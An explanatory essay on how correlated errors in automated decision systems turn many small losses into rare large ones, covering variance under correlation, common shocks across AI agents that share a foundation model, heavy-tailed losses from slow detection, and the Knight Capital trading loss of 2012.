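# Correlated errors in automated decisions: how many small losses become one large loss

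## Why do many small automated decisions look safe?

In automated decision-making, software decides individual cases, such as whether to approve a card payment, grant a loan or pay a benefit, without a person reviewing each one. Banks, insurers, airlines, shops and government agencies use it. Most of these decisions put little money at risk, and the people who run the systems know that some will be wrong. They accept this because they expect the errors to average out, so the total loss over many decisions should stay close to an amount they can forecast and budget for.

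That expectation is sound if errors are independent, so that one wrong decision doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. It can fail badly if errors are correlated and tend to occur together. In software, an obvious source of correlation is a single defect in code, a model, data or a rule that affects many decisions. Engineers call this a common cause. Such a defect can now affect many companies, because they build separate products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Some of those products are AI agents, which use software tools to take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record, whereas older systems only produced text or a score.

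### How firms came to drop the review

Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris described the spread of automated decisions in *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2005. In the 1970s, managers used "decision support" programs, which helped skilled users analyse data but left them to make the decision and carry it out in another application. The newer systems were part of the normal flow of work, and they both made decisions and carried them out. Airlines, for instance, used them to set fares based on seat availability and the time of purchase. In InformationWeek's *Q&A with Business Guru Tom Davenport*, Davenport recommended considering automation for decisions that firms make often and have to make quickly, such as those on mortgages and insurance policies. A mortgage is not a small decision, so his case rested more on frequency and speed than on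 low stakes.

The volume of decisions has grown considerably since. In *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, Michael Ross and James Taylor describe businesses that make millions of "micro-decisions" a day, each about a single customer, product or transaction. That is far more than people with spreadsheets could handle, so managers make "decisions about decisions" instead, choosing the rules and parameters that the software applies. *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 1*, a commentary on Ross and Taylor by the consultancy Blue Polaris, lists four arrangements, ranging from a person involved in every decision to no person involved at all. In the firm's experience, clients who start automating generally move toward having people handle only the exceptions.

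### The averaging argument

Suppose a card issuer's software screens a million payments a day for fraud. About 10,000 of those payments are fraudulent, the software blocks nine in ten of them, and each of the 1,000 or so that get through costs the issuer $100. Each payment therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a loss, and the expected loss is ten cents per payment, or $100,000 a day.

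Suppose a human check costs $1 per payment. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would cost $1 million a day and save only $100,000, and customers would have to wait at the till. So the issuer does without review, but it needs some assurance that the daily loss will be close to $100,000. The law of large numbers provides this assurance. As the number of independent decisions grows, the average loss per decision becomes more likely to be close to its expected value.

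The rate at which this happens follows from a short calculation. Write μ for the expected loss on one decision, σ for its standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around the expected one) and n for the number of decisions. The expected total is n times μ. When losses are independent their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, simply add up. The total therefore has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. As a share of the expected total, the spread is

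σ√n / (nμ) = (σ/μ) × (1/√n)

A hundred times as many decisions brings a hundred times the expected loss but only ten times the spread. For the card issuer μ is $0.10 and σ is about $3.16, which gives:

| Decisions | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $316 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $3,161 | 3.2% |
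| 100,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $31,607 | 0.32% |

The middle row shows one day's business. On about 19 days in 20, the loss will fall between $94,000 and $106,000, so it varies little from day to day.

The argument requires only that the issuer know the error rate and that the rate stay constant, so it holds even if the software isn't especially good. By the law of large numbers, one day of a million payments is enough to estimate the rate to within several percent. Daily losses also vary so little that the issuer can use the budget to detect problems. A $120,000 day would be more than six standard deviations above the expected figure, which would almost never happen by chance, so someone should check the software if it does.

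### The same reasoning in banking rules

The idea of treating losses as a running cost is much older than automated decision software. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight wrote that a business could convert its losses "into fixed costs" by calculating over a large number of ventures, but only if it knew the numerical probability of every possible outcome.

Bank supervisors have built the idea into their rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind an international standard for bank capital, which absorbs losses when profits and reserves cannot. Some borrowers always default, and banks regard the average loss from these defaults as "a cost component of doing business", which they cover through interest and provisions. The expected loss on a loan is the probability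 of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. A lender whose credit-scoring software accepts borrowers with a 2% chance of default, on $5,000 balances of which it would lose 60%, should expect to lose $60 per borrower and can price its loans accordingly. Capital covers unexpected losses, the large and infrequent ones above that average. The Basel Framework, as the Bank for International Settlements published it in August 2026, still assigns capital to unexpected losses and deals with expected ones separately.

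The Basel Committee also explained that in a large book of small loans, the risks specific to each borrower tend to cancel out. Risks that affect many borrowers together, such as trouble in an industry or a region, remain no matter how many borrowers the lender adds. The Committee's capital formula includes a correlation term to account for these shared risks.

Supervisors classed losses from malfunctioning software as operational risk, separate from losses on defaulting borrowers. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, and supervisors applied the averaging argument to it much more narrowly. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Draft Basel II NPR* (2006), US regulators proposed letting a bank leave expected operational losses out of its capital requirement if it had reserves or similar funds to cover them, but only where the losses were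 highly predictable and routine. After talking to the industry and looking at the data, the regulators could identify only two sources of such losses, credit card fraud and the processing of securities trades. *Regulators won't charge against expected op losses*, a trade-press report on the international negotiations, also used card fraud as its example.

According to the final rule *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Federal Register, 2007), banks proposed adding fraud on debit cards, cheques and home-equity credit lines, as well as small, predictable legal claims, to the list of expected operational losses. One bank wanted to exclude expected operational losses from the calculation, arguing that its prices already covered them. The agencies kept their definition but promised to apply it flexibly. They also listed greater use of automated technology among the factors increasing operational risk,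 and identified a number of very large losses across the industry as a major source of unexpected losses.

This is good evidence that the averaging argument is right about card fraud, but weak evidence that it is right about anything else. Regulators under industry pressure to be lenient could identify only two kinds of operational loss that clearly qualified. Card fraud also has features that many automated decisions lack: a cap on each loss, a long record of past cases, and thousands of thieves who mostly don't coordinate.

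### Samuelson's warning

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson criticized a careless version of the argument. He had offered some lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take the bet if he could make it 100 times. He thought the law of averages would then protect him from an overall loss.

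In one sense it would, because the colleague needs only 34 correct calls out of 100 to come out ahead, and the chance of that is above 99%. But the most he can lose has risen from $100 to $10,000. By the formula above, his expected gain rises from $50 to $5,000 and the standard deviation rises from $150 to $1,500, so the spread is ten times larger in dollars but smaller relative to the gain.

Samuelson's other example was a company that insures ships. If it doubles the number of ships it insures, it doubles the range of its possible losses. Each owner of the company becomes safer when the risk from the same ships is shared among twice as many owners. Samuelson in effect told his colleague to divide his risk in the same way, by asking for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2.

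Samuelson also proved that someone who maximises expected utility (average satisfaction across all outcomes, weighted by probability), and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, must also refuse any sequence of such bets. He would turn down the last toss however the earlier ones went, which makes the one before it effectively the last, and so on back to the first. Economists still argue over how much this rules out, but the debate doesn't affect the arithmetic of the ships. Samuelson noted that the result doesn't hold if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting long runs of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) revisits the problem.

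When a card issuer grows from a million payments a day to a hundred million, its losses become more predictable as a percentage, but its worst possible day becomes a hundred times worse. At a million payments a day, the worst case is that all 10,000 frauds get through and cost $1 million. The issuer ignores that possibility, and is right to do so if errors are independent. Each fraud has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, so the chance that all of them do on the same day is one in 1 followed by ten thousand zeros. But a faulty software update that switched off the filter would cause the same $1 million loss, and such an update is much more likely.

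### Three assumptions

The averaging argument therefore assumes that each loss is small, that errors are independent, and that someone stops a fault before it affects many decisions.

In the card example, a credit limit keeps each loss small. Other decisions have no such limit, and their losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than it would under an exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, each additional million dollars of loss cuts the probability by the same factor. With a heavy tail, each additional million eventually cuts it by less and less, so the largest single loss can exceed all the others combined. The √n result also requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. An AI agent with permission to move funds or delete records could plausibly produce heavy-tailed losses, since the harm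 from one bad action has little to do with how routine the task looked.

Independence is harder to check because ordinary loss records contain little evidence of it. A fraud filter that fails completely one day in ten years looks identical on every other day to one that never fails. A US capital rule in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, requires attention to "dependence", which it defines as a measure of the association among operational losses. Ross and Taylor's description of the manager's job also suggests that errors may not be independent. A million micro-decisions may each be tiny, but the rule behind them is a single decision, and a mistake in it affects every case where the rule applies.

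How much a shared flaw costs depends heavily on the time to detection, which is how long the flaw acts before someone notices and stops it. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule might get a couple of hundred cases wrong before a supervisor catches it the next morning, while the card issuer's software handles about 700 payments a minute. At Knight Capital in 2012, a fault operating at machine speed did great damage while staff were still looking for it. Slow faults can be just as bad, particularly where losses take time to surface. In card fraud, the issuer may hear of a loss only when a cardholder reads a statement. With the filter off, the issuer in the example loses an extra $900,000 a day. The flaw costs about $37,500, less than half an ordinary day's fraud, if an engineer notices within the hour, but $27 million if nobody notices for a month.

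## How does a shared flaw change the total loss?

The √n result depends on errors being independent, so that their variances simply add. If errors tend to occur together, every pair of decisions also adds to the variance of the total. A large operation has so many pairs that a correlation too weak to notice in daily work can still account for most of the spread in the total.

### The variance of correlated errors

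Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day. Each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each error costs €100. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × €100, or €10,000 a day. Correlation doesn't change this figure, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are independent.

It does change the spread. Write n for the number of decisions and p for the chance that any one of them is wrong. Count an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0, so that a single decision has a variance of p(1 − p). The error correlation, ρ (rho), measures how far two decisions err together. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. If ρ is the same for every pair, the covariance of any two decisions is ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of errors is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair:

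np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Correlation multiplies the variance by the term in square brackets. Ten thousand decisions form almost 100 million ordered pairs, so a ρ of only 0.0001 doubles the variance.

The formula also leads to the effective number of decisions, which is the number of independent decisions whose average would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated ones. The average of m independent decisions has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The average of the n correlated decisions has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. These are equal when

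m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the company in the example, the results are:

| ρ | If one decision is wrong, chance that another is | Standard deviation of the daily loss | Effective number of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00% | €995 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | €1,407 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.10% | €3,300 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | €10,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | €31,500 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | €99,500 | 1 |

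The second column, p + ρ(1 − p), shows that a small correlation is hard to spot. An auditor comparing pairs of decisions would need a great deal of data to tell 1.00% from 1.10%. Yet that correlation more than triples the standard deviation and reduces the company's effective number of decisions from 10,000 to about 900.

Making more decisions doesn't help much either. As n increases, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.01, going from 10,000 decisions a day to a million raises the effective number from 99 to just under 100. The standard deviation stays at about 100% of the expected loss, whereas with independent errors it would fall from 10% to 1%.

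### Why ρ does not determine the worst case

A standard deviation of €31,500 on an expected loss of €10,000 is clearly a warning, but it could describe very different companies.

At one company, a faulty update makes every decision wrong about one day in 1,000. On all other days, the error rate is 0.9% and errors are independent. The overall error rate, p, is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009, or almost exactly 1%. Errors are independent within each type of day, so all the correlation comes from the error rate changing between days. The covariance of two decisions on the same day therefore equals the variance of the daily error rate, which is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.991², or about 0.00098. Dividing this by p(1 − p), which is about 0.0099, gives a correlation ρ of about 0.1.

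At another company, the error rate varies from day to day. A standard model for this is the beta-binomial distribution, which draws each day's error rate from a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and treats errors as independent given that rate. The average error rate is α/(α + β), and ρ, the correlation between errors in two decisions on the same day, is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 1% and a ρ of 0.1 therefore require α = 0.09 and β = 8.91.

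| | Independent errors | Beta-binomial | Common shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Expected daily loss | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Standard deviation | €995 | €31,500 | €31,300 |
| Median day | €10,000 | €0 | €9,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% of days | about €13,000 | about €230,000 | about €110,000 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of days | about €13,500 | about €380,000 | €1,000,000 |
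| Chance of losing more than €500,000 in a day | practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Managers at the beta-binomial company would soon notice the problem, because more than half of their days would have no errors and about one day in 39 would cost over €100,000. At the company exposed to the shock, errors look independent on 999 days in 1,000, with daily losses close to €9,000. That company has a 69% chance of going a full year without a shock, and an analyst who estimated ρ from such a year's records would get roughly zero.

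Which company is riskier depends on how extreme a day one considers. The beta-binomial company loses about twice as much as the company with the shock on the worst 1% of days, but the company with the shock loses well over twice as much as the other on the worst 0.1%. Different shocks can also produce the same average error rate and ρ. If a flaw made half of all decisions wrong about once in 245 days, with an error rate of 0.8% otherwise, ρ would again be about 0.1, and the bad day would cost €500,000.

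Credit analysts have the same difficulty with loans. In *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, Babbs and Johnson (1999) worked out the exact limits that a default probability and a default correlation place on the number of defaults in a pool of borrowers. Those limits are extremely wide, so the two numbers determine the chance of severe losses "only very loosely". An estimate of ρ is therefore useful for forecasting ordinary variation, but knowing the worst case also requires knowing what makes the errors occur together.

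### A common shock across many agents

For AI agents, the obvious candidate for the source of a shared flaw is a common foundation model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, analyses this case. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. At a tail level τ of 0.99, that share is the worst 1%.

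They assumed that each agent's loss has two parts. One is an ordinary loss with mean μ, independent of every other agent's. The other comes from a shock, such as a bad model update, that occurs with probability q and adds a loss of M to the average agent. Their Theorem 2.4 concerns the average loss per agent as the number of agents grows, and the proof takes four steps:

1. The average loss per agent is the average ordinary loss plus, if the shock occurs, the average shock loss.
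2. As the number of agents grows, the law of large numbers brings the average ordinary loss to μ. It does nothing to the shock loss, because the same shock appears in every agent's total.
3. In the limit, the average loss can therefore take only two values: μ without a shock and μ + M with one.
4. If q is no larger than 1 − τ, all the shocks fit inside the worst 1 − τ of outcomes and make up a fraction q/(1 − τ) of them. Averaging over those outcomes gives

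expected shortfall per agent → Mq/(1 − τ) + μ

The expected loss per agent is Mq + μ. The expected shortfall per agent is higher by Mqτ/(1 − τ), which doesn't depend on the number of agents. Without a shock, q is zero and the expected shortfall per agent falls to μ, because independent losses average out.

In the example, suppose 10,000 agents each make one decision a day. Their ordinary loss averages €0.90 and the shock raises it to €100, so M is €99.10 and q is 0.001. (Nagaraj and Lee add the shock to the ordinary loss. Here a decision can't be wrong twice, but the limit is the same.) The expected loss is €1 per agent. The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days is €99.10 × 0.001/0.01 + €0.90, or €10.81 per agent. The total is €108,100 for 10,000 agents and €10.81 million for a million agents. The first total is slightly below the €110,000 in the table because some ordinary variation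 remains with that many agents.

The expected shortfall depends heavily on τ. Over the worst 5% of days it is only €2.88 per agent, because the average includes days without a shock. Over the worst 0.1% it is the full €100. A company that sets its reserves by the worst 5% of days would hold less than a thirtieth of what the shock would cost.

In a numerical example, Nagaraj and Lee set M to 1, μ to 0.15, q to 0.03 and τ to 0.95. The formula gives an expected shortfall of 0.75 against an expected loss of 0.18, and the shortfall settled at 0.752 in a simulation with up to 2,048 agents. This match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameters illustrative and warn against using them to make quantitative claims about any real system.

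The theorem also depends on the assumption that new agents are as exposed to the shock as the existing ones. If a company doubled its fleet by adding agents that the shock didn't affect, M would fall by half for the average agent, and so would the gap. The theorem takes as given how often such shocks occur and how many agents they reach, which are what matter in practice. Nagaraj and Lee also model agents that react to one another. They argue that better detection can't reduce the expected shortfall from irreversible harm, but that structural measures can, such as removing an agent's ability to do the harm or exposing fewer agents to the shock.

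### The credit model behind it

The idea comes from finance. Nagaraj and Lee describe their theorem for a fleet of agents as the counterpart of results by Oldrich Vasicek and Michael Gordy on large loan portfolios. In *Loan portfolio value* (2002), Vasicek built on his notes from 1987 and 1991 to derive the distribution of losses on a portfolio in which a single factor links all the borrowers.

In Vasicek's model a borrower defaults if the value of his assets falls too low by the time the loan is due. van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, sets out the standard version. Each borrower has a score

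z = √r × f + √(1 − r) × ε

where f is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if z falls below a threshold t, which the analyst sets to match the overall default probability. The number r is the correlation between two borrowers' scores.

Once f is known, only luck separates the borrowers, so their defaults are independent. Each defaults with probability

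Φ[(t − √r × f) / √(1 − r)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large portfolio the share of borrowers who default will be almost exactly this probability. The luck averages out and f does not, so the bank's remaining uncertainty is about f alone. The loss in a bad year then follows from putting a bad value of f into the formula. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (2004), a note Vasicek wrote in 1989, describes the resulting distribution as "highly skewed": most years are better than average, and a few are much worse.

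The formula for the bad year is the basis of the Basel capital rules. For loans with a 1% default probability, the rules set r at 0.193, and the formula implies that about 14% of borrowers default in a one-in-1,000 year. If errors in the 10,000 decisions followed the same pattern, there would be about 1,400 errors on the one-in-1,000 day, costing about €140,000, compared with about €13,000 if the errors were independent.

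r differs from the error correlation ρ because the scores can move together quite strongly while defaults, being rare, coincide much less often. On van der Burgt's figures, with r at 0.193, the probability that two borrowers both default is 0.0326%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.023. Using 0.193 as ρ in the variance formula would overstate the correlation more than eightfold.

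Van der Burgt also derived the variance for a portfolio of limited size, and his formula is the same as the one for n correlated errors, in different notation. He then simulated portfolios of 2 to 2,000 borrowers and found that adjusting for size matters only below about 100 borrowers. Above that number, adding borrowers does little to reduce the share of its portfolio that a bank could lose in a very bad year.

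In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) applied the same one-factor model to language models to study how far combining many models' answers can reduce errors on true-or-false questions. If errors were independent, adding models would make the combined answer almost certain to be right, but a common factor limits the improvement. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. By their formula, even the best way of combining infinitely many models would still be wrong about 12% of the time.

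Loans and software flaws differ in ways that affect how well the credit model applies to software. Vasicek's common factor varies continuously because an economy can be bad to any degree, but a bug may be either present or absent, which is closer to Nagaraj and Lee's shock. Banks also have decades of default records. According to Kupiec's *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, the standard model assumes that the default probability is fixed and known. A company that has just started using a new AI agent can't assume that about the agent's error rate.

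### Correlated losses need not be heavy-tailed

The company makes 10,000 decisions a day and loses at most €100 on each, so it can't lose more than €1 million in a day, whatever ρ is. Heavy-tailed losses have no such limit, so a loss ten times larger than the previous record is always possible.

The difference matters because bounded losses still average out when many independent ones are pooled. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies like the one with the shock, and their shocks are unrelated. It should expect to pay about €100 million a day, with a standard deviation of only about €3 million. The insurer can routinely absorb a loss that would be disastrous for one company. If one flaw hit all 10,000 companies at once, the insurer would owe €10 billion, a limit that may be too high to help. With a heavy enough tail, pooling fails even when the losses are independent, because one loss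 can outweigh all the rest.

A flaw in small decisions can produce a heavy tail only if something removes the ceiling on the total loss. The flaw might keep affecting new decisions until somebody stops it, so their number has no fixed limit. The amount at stake in each decision might rise while the flaw is active. Or the error might spread, as when one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input. Short calculations show how each can lead to a power law, a common type of heavy tail in which the chance of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−a), where the exponent a is positive. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

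### Heavy tails from slow detection

Suppose the faulty update now stays active until someone detects it, instead of always ending after a day. The company loses €1 million a day, so the total loss is €1 million times the number of days to detection. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the shape of a distribution, so the loss has a heavy tail if and only if the time to detection does.

If staff have the same chance of noticing the flaw in every hour that it's active, the time to detection follows an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail. If detection takes one day on average, the chance that the flaw lasts more than 10 days and costs over €10 million is about 1 in 22,000. The chance that it lasts more than 100 days is practically zero.

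Now suppose the time to detection still averages one day but follows a power law with exponent 1.5. The flaw lasts at least eight hours, and the chance that it lasts longer than t days is (1/(3t))^1.5. The chance of a loss above €10 million is about 1 in 160, and above €100 million about 1 in 5,200. The average loss hasn't changed, but the variance is infinite, as it is for any power law with an exponent of 2 or less, so the √n rule no longer applies.

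There is a plausible reason why detection times might look like this. Some flaws set off alarms or bring complaints within minutes, while others affect people who don't know that anything is wrong. Suppose each flaw has its own constant rate of detection, and these rates vary between flaws according to a gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1/b. Averaging over all flaws, the chance that one survives beyond time t is

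(1 + t/b)^(−a)

For large t, this is a power law with exponent a. Each flaw alone has an exponential waiting time, so the heavy tail comes entirely from mixing flaws with different detection rates. The exponent a is smaller when more of the flaws are nearly undetectable. This shows how a heavy tail could arise, but only records of actual losses could establish that real detection times have one.

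### Heavy tails from growing errors

A loss that grows while the flaw is active can have a heavy tail even if staff reliably detect the flaw quickly. Suppose the total loss starts at L₀ and grows at a constant rate g, perhaps because the error spreads from one system to the next or because the stakes keep rising. After time t, the loss is L₀e^(gt). Suppose also that staff detect the flaw at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it lasts longer than t is e^(−λt).

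For the loss to exceed some amount x, the flaw has to last longer than ln(x/L₀)/g. The chance of that is

e^(−λ ln(x/L₀)/g) = (x/L₀)^(−λ/g)

which is a power law with exponent λ/g. Exponential growth and exponential waiting times are both unremarkable, and a heavy tail results from their combination. The average loss is L₀λ/(λ − g) if λ is greater than g. If λ is equal to g or smaller, the average is infinite, because the loss grows at least as fast as the chance of its surviving that long declines.

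Suppose the loss starts with one €100 error and staff take a day on average to find the flaw, so λ is 1 per day:

| Growth rate g, per day | Time for the loss to double | Exponent λ/g | Average loss | Chance of exceeding €1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33 hours | 2 | €200 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.8 | 21 hours | 1.25 | €500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 17 hours | 1 | infinite | 1 in 10,000 |
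| 2 | 8 hours | 0.5 | infinite | 1 in 100 |

A fourfold increase in the growth rate makes a million-euro loss a million times more likely. Faster detection reduces the risk just as sharply. At a growth rate of 1, cutting the average time to detection from a day to half a day raises the exponent from 1 to 2, and the chance of losing more than €1 million falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. If the loss instead accumulates at a steady €1 million a day, halving every detection time only halves the loss.

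Past incidents may give little warning of how large a loss can get. When the growth and detection rates are both 1 per day, half of all incidents cost less than €200. If a company had recorded 50 incidents, the largest would typically have cost about €7,000. The true average cost is infinite, but the average of those 50 would look like a sensible basis for a budget.

A real company's loss stops growing when the flaw has affected every customer it can, the accounts are empty or the company fails. This limit makes the average loss finite, but the average can depend mainly on where the limit lies. At a growth rate of 2 per day, the average is about €20,000 if losses stop at €1 million and about €630,000 if they stop at €1 billion. The 99% of incidents that cost less than €1 million would be the same in both cases.

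## What happened at Knight Capital in 2012?

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. For about 45 minutes its computers bought and sold shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted, and within a week it needed a rescue.

Knight was a market maker. It offered to buy shares from other brokers or sell shares to them, and earned the small difference between its two prices. According to Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, its US share-dealing business averaged 3.6 million trades a day in 2011 and brought in $672 million that year, or about 74 cents a trade. Software handled the vast majority of its market making. Because Knight earned so little on each trade, it looks like a business in which errors should average out.

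The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the loss. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, is the most detailed account of what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so they were never challenged in court. Knight's annual report also attributes the event to new trading software, and its figure for the loss is within a few million dollars of the SEC's.

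### How the fault built up

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS took a customer's order, known as the parent, and split it into smaller child orders according to how many shares were available and where. Until 2003, one of the functions that did this was Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as exchanges executed the child orders, and Power Peg stopped sending orders once it had filled the parent.

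Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS because another application needed it. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so it missed the defect, which did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. To switch on the new code, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight deleted Power Peg from every server.

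On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the same flag would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS processed some early orders for the new programme, and an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

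No step in this history would have caused the loss on its own. For example, if the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled each order on the eighth server and then stopped.

### Forty-five minutes of orders

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

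The defective code processed 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it hadn't meant to buy. It was short the other 74 stocks by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

Knight Capital (2012) announced the next day that it had traded out of the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. The annual report later put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. Dividing the SEC's rounded figure of $460 million in different ways gives:

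| Unit | Number | Average loss per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share traded | 397 million | $1.16 |
| Execution | 4 million | $115 |
| Customer order | 212 | $2.2 million |
| Minute | 45 | $10 million |

On 1 August the faulty code built up a large position in one direction in each of the 154 stocks. On a normal day a market maker both buys and sells each stock, so its purchases and sales largely offset one another. Neither the number of executions nor their average size would have stood out on its own. Four million executions is only slightly more than Knight's US share-dealing business handled on an average day in 2011, and the average execution was for about 100 shares.

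The trading loss was nearly two and a half times Knight's pre-tax earnings for 2011 and close to a third of its shareholders' equity at the end of that year. Knight's share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, based on the daily figures in Popper's New York Times article, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). On 6 August, a group of investors put $400 million into Knight. It merged with GETCO, another trading company, in July 2013.

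### Why each trade lost so much

A mistaken trade of this size would normally cost very little. If Knight had bought 100 shares by accident and sold them a moment later for a cent less, it would have lost $1. The average loss of $115 was much higher because Knight's own orders were moving the prices at which it traded.

The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from the previous night's close of $3.50 to above $14, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Knight's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down. It then had to reverse those trades, and in Popper's account the losses appear to have come from reselling the overpriced shares at lower prices.

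Cancelling the trades would have avoided this. But the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, including Wizzard, according to The Trade, a financial trade publication.

Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, used the event to study how trading pressure affects a market. Stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved about 4% in the direction of its trades, and prices took a day to return to normal. A 4% reversal on positions of $6.65 billion would cost about $270 million, so on this rough estimate the price moves account for only part of the loss. The same stocks also became substantially harder to trade, which would have made it more expensive for Knight to close its positions.

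A simple model shows how quickly such a loss can grow. Suppose each share Knight buys in a stock raises the price by a small amount k. After N shares the price has risen by kN, and Knight has overpaid by an average of kN/2 per share. If it later sells at the original price, it loses

N × kN/2 = kN²/2

Doubling the number of shares therefore quadruples the loss. If the orders had also arrived at a steady rate, a fault that ended after ten minutes would have cost about $23 million, while the last of the 45 minutes would have added about $20 million. These figures are only illustrative, because price impact usually grows more slowly than the number of shares, and Knight's orders probably didn't arrive at a steady rate. But the early minutes probably cost less than the average of $10 million a minute, and the later ones more.

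This is a case of the stakes in each decision rising while a flaw is active. If the loss after time t is ct², and staff stop the fault at a constant rate λ, the chance of a loss above x is

e^(−λ√(x/c))

The square root makes the losses heavy-tailed even though the delays are not, but the tail is lighter than the power laws that exponential growth produces.

### What the market access rule required

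US brokers were already under a legal duty to prevent this kind of event. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. The broker in the example takes two minutes to notice, less than a twentieth as long as the fault at Knight lasted, and by then the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

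The rule required brokers to have automatic controls that acted before an order reached the exchange. The controls had to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that appeared to be a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicated others.

The controls also had to count orders when a firm sent them, rather than when the exchange executed them. One commenter asked the SEC to let firms count only executed orders. The SEC refused because a firm's exposure could build up too fast, but it let firms discount orders unlikely to be executed. Firms had to review their controls regularly, and their chief executives had to certify each year that the controls complied.

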